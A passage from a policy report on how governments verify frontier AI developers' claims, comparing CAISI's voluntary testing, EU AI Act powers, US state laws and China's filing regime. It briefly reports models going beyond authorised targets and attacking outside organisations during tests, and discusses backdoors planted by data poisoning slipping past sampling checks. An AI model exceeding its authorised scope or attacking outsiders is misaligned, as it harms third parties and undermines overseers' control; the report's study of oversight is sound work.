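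CAISI's leadership has been just as unsettled. Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lasted four days as its director in April 2026. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but the Washington Post reported that White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. Mitchell (2026) first reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that he would leave CAISI, then corrected the claim.

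Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July. NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The department gave CyberScoop no further details about why Fall had left. Companies that hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards off need to trust the people who receive it, and CAISI had three different leaders between April and July.

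The Burns case also points to a hiring problem that any testing institute will face. People who know how to get the best performance from frontier models often learned this at a company that makes them. An institute needs their skill, but hiring them invites doubts about its independence, both at home and in a rival government.

Computing costs are a smaller problem, at least for tests of finished models. A full-length run of The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so testers could afford enough attempts to detect even a rare success. If a model completed the attack 5 per cent of the time, they would need 59 attempts, costing about $5,000, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. At a 1 per cent success rate, they would need 299 attempts, costing about $25,000. Newer models may cost more per run, and open-weight models need hardware. Even so, money for tokens is likely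 to be easier to find than experts who can design a realistic attack and interpret the results.

Secure facilities and cleared staff are even scarcer. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November that outside testing organisations lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reported. The order relies instead on the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes CISA as "in tatters". The administration has cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. In November Senate appropriators instead proposed giving the agency about $2.68 billion, $77 million more than in 2026, including over $60 million to fill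 critical posts.

That leaves the NSA as the strongest of the three. It has experts in attacking computers and long experience of handling secrets, but its findings would be the hardest for Washington to share. A detailed account of how the NSA tested a model could reveal its methods of attack, and without such an account Beijing would have little reason to accept the result.

CAISI is also looking for ways to test models without taking possession of them. In March it partnered with OpenMined to develop evaluation methods that keep data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). If such methods work on the largest models, an institute could run its tests on a company's machines without exposing the questions to the company or the weights to the government. Companies would have less reason to refuse deeper access.

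### Should access stay voluntary?

The best argument for voluntary access is that it has already produced results. CAISI carried out its 40 evaluations although Congress had passed no broad law on AI. NIST says its agreements are flexible enough to keep up with the technology. A law written in 2024 might have required tests that the best models now pass every time.

Companies may also be more open when they volunteer. OpenAI included a summary of AISI's findings in its own document on Astra, including the runs in which the model went beyond its authorised targets. A company facing a legal demand might provide only what its lawyers said it must. Engineers on both sides can speak more freely about an unfinished model if a bad result does not automatically block its release. Senator Budd called NIST's team "a trusted resource" for the leading developers, and a regulator with the power to punish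 them might struggle to keep that reputation.

The companies are under some pressure to cooperate, though. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that they saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". If that is an important motive, cooperation depends partly on the threat of compulsion, and the order weakened that threat a month later by not authorising licensing. Companies that expect no penalty for staying out may offer less access as testing takes longer or produces more embarrassing results.

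The main argument against voluntary testing is that a developer with a worrying model has the strongest reason to keep it from testers. Under the August framework, nobody has to disclose that a model was withheld, and outsiders cannot tell a company that got a bad result from one that never submitted its model. Gottheimer argues for this reason that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, and he has introduced a bill that would make reviews compulsory.

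A compulsory system would change which statements a government could support. With one willing company, a government can say "our institute tested this model and found that it can do at least this". To make a statement about every frontier model in the country, it would need access to all of them, including models whose developers would refuse voluntary testing. Testers with legal rights would still need skill, time and secure computers, and a government could still suppress their findings or keep allies out.

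## Legal powers to demand information and inspect

A government with legal powers can name the documents it wants, set a deadline and punish a false answer, whereas a company that volunteers for testing can decide what to show and when to stop. The European Union has such powers over AI models under its AI Act of 2024 and has used them since August 2026. The United States has no comparable federal law, although California and New York have passed disclosure laws. The United Kingdom has no law on frontier models. China instead assesses services before they launch.

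The table leaves out bills that no legislature has passed.

| | Who it covers | What officials can demand | Testing or entry | Cost of a false answer | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI models | Developers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market | Technical documentation and other information needed to check compliance | Testing, with access to the weights if needed; no entry | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Information requests since August 2026 |
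| EU, AI systems | Developers' products built on their own models; AI in the largest online platforms | Records, data and explanations from staff | Both, but entry only to premises in the EU | Up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover | Inspection power added in July 2026 |
| US, federal | No AI-specific duties | No AI-specific power | Testing by agreement | Up to five years in prison for a deliberate lie to an agency | Voluntary evaluations by CAISI |
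| California | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train; most duties start at $500 million in revenue | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Neither | Up to $1 million per violation | Duties in force since January 2026 |
| New York | Large developers, as in California | Similar to California | Neither | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
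| UK | No frontier AI law | No AI-specific power | Testing by agreement | No AI-specific penalty | Voluntary evaluations by AISI |

### What Brussels can demand

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese ones, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its strictest rules for models cover *general-purpose models with systemic risk*, meaning highly capable models that could do damage on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The company in the earlier example, with 100,000 chips running at 35 per cent of peak speed, would reach it in a little over three days.

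A notification shows that a model has passed the threshold, but not whether training stopped there or continued to fifty times as many operations. *Article 91* lets the European Commission request the documentation that developers must keep, along with "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether they comply with the Act. That documentation must include the amount of computation used for training, the length of the run, the model's energy consumption and a description of the data. The Act does not require a company to document its total stock of chips, so the Commission would struggle to use this power to check a declaration about computing capacity.

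*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act also allows the European Commission's AI Office to test a model itself if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance. Even if it does not suspect a breach, the office can test a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

Article 92 mentions access through an API (the connection through which software sends requests to a model) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified that this can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs. Officials can demand every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The company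 must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, which arguably means it must switch off safeguards if testers need to see what the model can do without them.

The Commission can also make the company turn off logs of what the testers do, which helps to keep the test questions secret.

As written, this power goes well beyond the published terms of CAISI's agreements, which do not mention weights. It would let the AI Office run the tests that AISI and CAISI run, even if the developer was unwilling, and confirm which model it had tested.

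### Premises and training records

Article 92 does not let officials enter a building. It is confined to technical means and tools, and the regulation only fills in its details. That limit applies even if a lawyer argues that access to "the infrastructure used for hosting" a model includes the data centre, since the machines are there. Where EU lawmakers wanted inspectors to enter premises, they wrote the power out at length and added safeguards.

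They did so in the same month for AI *systems*, the products people use, such as a chatbot. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, inserted a new Article 75a into the Act. It allows the AI Office to enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. National police can help if someone obstructs the inspectors. The inspectors have to get a court's authorisation where national law requires it.

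This power has three limits that matter for checking a declaration. First, it applies to systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, but not to a model on its own. Second, it covers only premises in the EU, while Colossus 2 and most of the other largest sites run by American companies are in the United States. Third, inspectors can use it only to check compliance with the rules for systems, and many of those rules do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

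An inspector in a company's European office could perhaps copy documents about a training run if they were relevant to the safety of the resulting chatbot. However, the regulation restricts the use of anything collected this way to the purposes of the AI Act, so the Commission probably could not give the documents to a foreign government to reassure it.

Neither Article 92 nor the July regulation mentions training logs, checkpoints or training data. Officials would have to request them as additional information under Article 91 and show that they needed them to assess compliance, for instance because they doubted a company's documented figure for training compute. Wanting to confirm the figure before passing it to Beijing would not be a sufficient reason.

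Even then, the company would select the files and send them. Article 91 does not require the company to preserve records or hash them in advance, so officials could not rule out later editing. Brussels can therefore check a declaration about what a model can do more directly than one about how the company trained it.

### The first requests

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for models, including by fines, on 2 August 2026. Developers have had to follow most of these rules for new models since August 2025, and have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

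The AI Office sent its first requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday. One set of requests concerned model safety and security, external testing, and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

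The requests appear to be legally binding, although they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, but it can be fined if it gives a misleading answer. Article 91, which covers models, has no such voluntary version. It obliges the developer to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. Mondaq also describes the requests as legally binding.

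Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not at first name the companies that had received information requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked outside organisations during tests. The AI Office sent the requests because it found the documents that the two companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Officials were therefore not limited to what the companies had chosen to disclose.

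Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies to its information requests from more than 30 companies, including some from China. A developer that publishes its model's weights is still subject to the rules if the model poses systemic risk. The EU may thus be the first government outside China to receive answers about Chinese models under threat of a fine. The Commission has not published the answers, and a request does not mean that the company broke any rule.

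Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the models were being tested. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the narrower reading prevails, Brussels would lose its power over models before release, when the gap between what a company and outsiders know about them is widest.

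### What a false answer costs

A developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about a model can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine applies whether the error was careless or deliberate, which gives companies a reason to check their figures before sending them.

A fine deters lying only if the company thinks it might be caught. Suppose a company has a turnover of €50 billion and believes that the Commission would detect one false answer in ten. The maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, so the expected fine would be at most €150 million, which the company might accept to protect a model worth several times as much. In California, where the maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million, the same chance of detection would make the expected penalty at most $100,000.

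Under the July regulation, the Commission can also keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and has initial evidence that the developer broke the rules. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. For a company with many European customers, losing the market for a few months could cost more than the fine.

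### Federal law in the United States

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their security and on the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The rule would also have covered cloud providers, according to TechTarget's *U.S. begins rulemaking for AI developers on riskiest models*. Alan Estevez, the department's under secretary for industry and security, said the reports would help officials understand what the most advanced AI systems could do.

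The proposal would have applied to training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and to clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Colossus 2, at about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second, is more than 20 times the second threshold. Companies would have reported every quarter on their current and planned activities, giving the US government declarations about all three kinds of fact: computing capacity, training runs and model capabilities.

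The department based its proposal on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. At the time, the act also allowed the government to take sworn testimony and to inspect a company's books and premises when necessary to administer the law. Anyone who wilfully refused could be imprisoned for up to a year or fined up to $10,000. An official who doubted a company's report might therefore have had the legal power to check it on site, which the AI Office lacks for models.

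The rule never took effect. It was meant to implement an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Trump's own Executive Order 14409 relies on companies to volunteer. A future president could try the same approach without a new AI law, but only while Congress keeps renewing the 1950 act. Companies would probably argue in court that a law about defence production does not allow the government to require regular reports on commercial software.

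Under existing federal law, anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years, even if the statement was voluntary. An executive who lies to CAISI about a model therefore commits a crime, even though the company can refuse to show CAISI the model. This makes a specific written statement from a named executive more useful to the government than a general assurance from the company's press office. The law offers no protection against honest mistakes, and little against technically accurate answers that leave out important information.

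### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Neither the American executive order nor CAISI's published agreements require a company to report on such models.

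SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they do so in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue, compared with 3 per cent in the EU.

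*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi, 2026), explains that under California's law, companies, which have most of the expertise, choose how to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies are supposed to verify their claims. The law does much more for disclosure than for verification. It gives the state no right to test a model or enter a data centre, though the attorney general could use general powers to subpoena records in an investigation. The report concludes that the state needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

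Whether the law covers a company can depend on a figure that only the company knows. The 90-day run in the earlier example exceeds California's threshold if the chips reached 35 per cent of peak speed, but not if they reached only 5 per cent. It exceeds the EU's threshold in both cases.

The two laws also count computation differently. The EU includes computation used to generate artificial training data, while SB 53 mentions the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If a company used 10 units of computation to generate text with one of its models and 3 units to train a model a tenth the size on that text, it would count 13 units under the EU law but could defend counting only 3 in California. A rival that obtained both figures might wrongly suspect the company of lying.

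New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's model but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the state's financial regulator will house a new oversight office. Illinois has passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, compares the three laws and argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument for the laws as domestic policy, but a government that wants to check a declaration would mainly get more declarations from them, backed by modest penalties.

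The reports also go to state officials, who don't conduct foreign policy. California can forward incident reports and risk summaries to the federal government. But if federal officials used one of these documents to reassure China, they would be passing on a company's own statement, which neither they nor state officials might have tested.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would give the federal government powers of its own. The most specific is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or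 radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model.

Under the bill, a developer could launch its model if the government missed the review deadline. Officials could not block a product simply by being slow, but the quality of the review would depend on staffing. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on 22 September, and the NSA might have had to review them all at the same time. A foreign government would need to know whether the NSA had finished its review or run out of time.

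The bill would also require a review only when a company first released a model or deployed a substantially modified version. A model kept for a company's own research would probably not be reviewed, but that would depend on how the Commerce Department defined deployment when it wrote the detailed rules.

In the Senate, Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a broader bill. In September, its outline was known only from unnamed sources cited by Reuters, whose account Stan (2026) relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in court. The negotiators had not published any text or settled who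 would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers would have to work with government experts to verify and test models.

The draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on how the senators write that clause, the federal government could gain the power to block models, but California could lose its reports on models that companies use internally. In the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan is reworking another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to Lau and colleagues. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models.

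The midterm elections in November changed the prospects for all of these bills. Democrats won at least 259 House seats, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will be able to choose which bills reach a vote, but they will lack the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate and the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a presidential veto. Trump has so far preferred voluntary arrangements, so a law on compulsory testing would need either his agreement or many Republican votes.

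From its first day, the new majority will be able to use congressional committees to compel companies to hand over documents and executives to testify. Lying to a committee's investigation is a crime. Senator Ed Markey joked after the election about how many subpoenas would follow. Committees might obtain facts that CAISI never asked for or could not publish. But they are a poor basis for regular assurance, because they tend to investigate after something has gone wrong, and each new majority chooses its own targets.

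### The United Kingdom and South Korea

The British government's testing institute, AISI, is one of the most capable in the world, but no law entitles it to access companies' models. If a company declines, ministers cannot order it to give access, as they found in September when American developers held back their new models. Britain's data protection regulator can demand information and, with notice, inspect premises, but only to check how an organisation handles personal data. It could ask whether a company trained its model on people's medical records, but not whether the model can attack a power grid.

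South Korea gives its inspectors a right of entry that the EU's AI Office lacks for models. Under its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, science ministry officials who suspect a breach can enter a company's offices and examine its books and documents. But the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a trivial sum for a large company, and the ministry promised companies at least a year's grace before imposing fines.

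### How far a legal power reaches

A state can compel a company only if the company has something there that it wants to keep, such as an office, assets or customers. The United States has the most leverage over the developers of the best closed models, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are all headquartered there, but it has almost no legal power to question them about those models. EU law grants the strongest powers, but the EU has few frontier developers of its own, so those powers depend on foreign companies wanting to sell in Europe.

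That dependence lets a company avoid the rules by staying out of the EU market. If it released a new model only to American customers, the EU would have little basis for demanding access to it. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, although the reason was a policy in Washington. A Chinese developer with no European staff or assets could ignore a fine. The Commission could then order it to withdraw its model, which would hurt a company that sells access through its own servers but do little about an open-weight model, because thousands of people could already have copies.

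If Parliament passed a law, Britain could directly compel one major developer, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. For the others, it would have to rely on the size of its market, which is much smaller than the EU's.

The Commission must also protect companies' business secrets, although the AI Act allows it to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. Without such an agreement, it could tell the US or Chinese government that it had examined a model and found no breach, but it would have to withhold most of the evidence.

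A legal right to documents also does not ensure that officials can tell whether the documents are accurate. If a company told the AI Office that its chips had run at 35 per cent of their peak speed, officials would need engineers to judge whether that was plausible, and ideally a way to repeat parts of the run. Otherwise they could check only whether the company had filled in every section and whether its figures were consistent.

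According to etailment, the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on companies' word about their most advanced models, and it is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. The Commission has not given details of the test environments. The Digital Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the usual budget negotiations.

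Until they are ready, the Commission can appoint independent experts to test models on its behalf. It has to consider whether these experts have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence. Many of the best candidates have had such contracts, including Irregular and Apollo Research, which both tested Astra for OpenAI this year. The Commission might therefore have to choose between a tester who already knows how to draw out the model's full capabilities and one who has not recently worked for its developer.

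## China's filing and security assessment before launch

A company needs officials' approval before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. No American, British or EU law requires prior approval to launch a general-purpose AI model. Beijing could therefore cite its officials' approval when reassuring another state, but the value of that approval depends on what they checked.

### Which services have to file

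The main rules for launching a chatbot in China are the Interim Measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. Article 17, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires a security assessment for generative AI services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice the CAC applies this requirement to most chatbots and content generators that are open to the public.

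Article 17 also requires an *algorithm filing*, which is an older procedure. According to an April 2026 overview by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, it began with rules on recommendation systems, such as news feeds and search rankings, and was extended by rules on synthetic media in January 2023. Under the 2022 rules, a provider has ten working days after launch to register what its algorithm does and submit its own assessment. The *generative AI filing* comes before launch and covers a particular service and the model behind it. The Hangzhou company may need both. If Beijing told a foreign government that a company "has filed", the foreign officials would need to ask which filing it meant.

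A company must file if it develops, fine-tunes or hosts a model itself, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a firm that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market. If its app only sends requests to a model that has already completed filing, the company just has to register the app with the local cyberspace office. Registration normally avoids a full review of the underlying model's training process and data, according to Sabio's companion guide, *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (2026).

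### The company's own assessment

The Hangzhou company starts by assessing itself or hiring an outside assessor. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, set out the first detailed criteria in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes them as the benchmark for the assessment in Article 17.

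A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has built on them since November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but it is designed to support filing, and a company that ignored it would presumably struggle to get its filing approved.

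The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial offences, including copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The remaining two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

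The company must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 types, with at least 50 for each political or discriminatory risk and 20 for each of the others. It also writes 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must answer. The questions it must answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics at all. The company has to update the questions every month. It then draws samples:

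| Sample | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
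| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90 per cent pass mark applies to the model's raw answers, before any filtering, which is similar to AISI's practice of testing models with their classifiers off. A sample of 1,000 is large enough for this purpose, because a model that answered acceptably 88 per cent of the time would reach the pass mark only about 3 per cent of the time.

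But an average can hide a complete failure on one subject. If the company wrote exactly 2,000 questions, including 50 on inciting separatism, a model that answered all 50 badly could still score 97.5 per cent overall. It could also pass the refusal test, where 20 questions on that subject out of 500 are only 4 per cent.

The sample of training data has the same limitation. It can pass with up to 160 unacceptable items out of 4,000. If someone had planted one poisoned item in every 10,000 to create a backdoor, the sample would have a one-in-three chance of including any, and the reader would still have to recognise it. The standard also requires companies to check their models for backdoors, but the assessor confirms this by reading technical plans and training records, without examining the model.

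Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how far officials can enforce its stricter parts, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese AI companies.

### What officials check themselves

The company submits its material to the local cyberspace office, and the CAC in Beijing completes the filing. Officials can put questions to the chatbot and judge the answers without relying on the company's report. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that local officials were testing models on large numbers of questions, many of them politically sensitive, and reviewing training data. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the paper that officials had worked in the company's conference room. The company failed at first, was given no clear explanation, and passed on its second attempt after a process that took months.

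Testing of this kind checks the finished service directly, but officials depend much more on the company for the rest of the assessment. Under the national standard, the assessor reads the company's logs of where it got its data, its contracts with data sellers, and its records of how it trained the workers who label the data. An official who repeats the sampling of training data still samples only what the company chose to present. The standard does not require the company to hash those files before training, so the company could remove awkward material from the copy it shows the assessor.

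The Interim Measures do give officials a way to go further. Under Article 19, a provider must explain its training data when officials inspect it, and must give them the technical and data support they need. AGORA's translation lists the data's "sources, models, types", but the Chinese word it renders as "models" means scale. An official who knew the amount of data could estimate the size of the training run:

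operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × tokens processed

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model that used 100 billion weights for each token and trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Officials would still have to rely on the company's statement of the number of tokens, unless they also obtained its records and repeated part of the run.

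Beijing's city government announced in February 2026 that it had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city had filed 216 large models, more than anywhere else in the country, and presented this as an achievement in building its digital economy. This gives its officials a reason to want companies to pass.

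### Publication and later checks

Once the Hangzhou company passes, the CAC adds its chatbot to a public list. The company must display the model's name and filing number in the app or on its product page. A user or a foreign embassy can see which filed model an app claims to use.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and another 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the CAC's notice of 20 November 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported that 748 services had filed by the end of 2025. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that one company can file several services, so these figures are not counts of models or companies.

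The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October, more than two a day, while America's CAISI has completed about two evaluations a month. The Chinese system covers far more products, but officials who approve them at that rate are unlikely to be looking for rare abilities that take experts weeks to draw out.

The notices list only services that succeeded, so outsiders cannot calculate how many companies the CAC turned away, or tell whether a missing company failed, withdrew or never applied.

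Companies also have to keep their filings up to date. On 9 November, the business news outlet Yicai reported that Apple had completed a filing to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops. After an important model update, however, the national standard requires the company to repeat its own assessment. A list entry from March may therefore describe a service whose model the company replaced in June, relying on tests that only it has seen.

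The CAC also looks for violations after launch. In June 2026 it opened a channel for public complaints about AI apps, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area"* (2026). By the end of July, the first stage of its campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The two public lists together had fewer than 1,600 entries at the end of June. Even if products were counted more generously in the campaign than on the lists, most of these products had probably never been through either procedure.

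Under the Interim Measures, officials can issue a warning, order corrections and, if a company refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. Other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data, carry their own penalties. Officials can also have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

### What the filing leaves out

The national standard does not require companies to report how many chips they used, how long a training run took or how many operations it needed. It also does not include a test of whether a model can break into a network or help someone make a biological weapon.

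Some of the assessment's questions come close to testing what a model can do. For example, a company might include a request for bomb-making instructions among its questions on terrorism. But the assessor would record whether the model refused, not whether it knew the answer. A model that could write a working cyberattack would pass if it reliably refused to do so.

Some models are not assessed because Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A company therefore does not have to file a model that only its own engineers use. A model offered only to customers abroad would also fall outside the Measures.

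A company that publishes an open-weight model is not obviously providing a service, but anyone who hosts the model for the Chinese public is. Several companies might therefore file services that run on the same weights. They would know how the model answers questions, but would not have its training records unless the developer shared them. The CAC could receive a truthful report from each company and still learn little about how the model was made.

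### The export register

Since October the Commerce Ministry has been collecting information that the CAC's procedure does not require. On 16 October 2026 it proposed 40 additions to China's list of export-controlled technologies and, with immediate effect, ordered companies to register any exports of these technologies in advance. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim register in earlier revisions of the list, and its *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) suggests that Beijing is gathering data before it decides what to license.

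Twenty-three of the additions concern AI. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft would restrict exports of the core technology of certain models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. The restrictions would apply to models that have at least two trillion parameters (weights) or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. This parameter threshold is easier to check than the compute thresholds in American and European law, because an official who has the weights can count them, but nobody can read the number of training operations from the finished file.

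The ministry's stated concern is also closer to what a rival state would want to know. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reported that a spokesperson cited technologies that let AI write and modify malicious code by itself, which attackers could use against critical infrastructure. To apply a rule on that basis, officials would need some way to measure that ability.

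DeepSeek and MiniMax had both completed registration by 22 October, six days after the announcement, along with procedures for open-sourcing their models and authorising their use overseas, according to a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) relayed the account's report. Six days would leave little time for a serious test of the models' hacking ability, so the ministry was probably recording the exports rather than examining the models.

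The draft also has wide exceptions. It excludes technology that is already public and promises automatic licences for open-source projects. According to the same state-linked account, customers abroad could keep using a restricted model through an API. Models that a company never exports would not appear on the register.

### Chinese tests for dangerous capabilities

Chinese institutions have begun to study risks that the filing does not cover. In September 2025, TC260 and other state bodies published the second version of an AI safety governance framework, which covers the loss of human control over AI and its misuse to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but is not legally binding. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but its article on AI sets no tests that developers must pass.

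The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has done the work most like AISI's. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. It also tested Chinese and American models for skills such as hacking, helping with biological and chemical weapons, and copying themselves to other machines, and reported that none had crossed its "red lines". Models have improved so much since then that the result now mainly shows that China has researchers who can run such tests. The laboratory belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network founded in February 2025 that also includes Tsinghua University and official research institutes. China presents the network as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, but the network began mainly as a channel for international contact and lacked AISI's large testing staff.

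Several state bodies also have relevant expertise, and some of them helped to draft the national standard, including China's national computer emergency response team, a cybersecurity certification centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax, which now have to meet the standard, also helped to draft it. Companies in many countries help to write technical standards, and their engineers know what is feasible. But a rival would have less reason to trust pass marks that the companies helped to choose.

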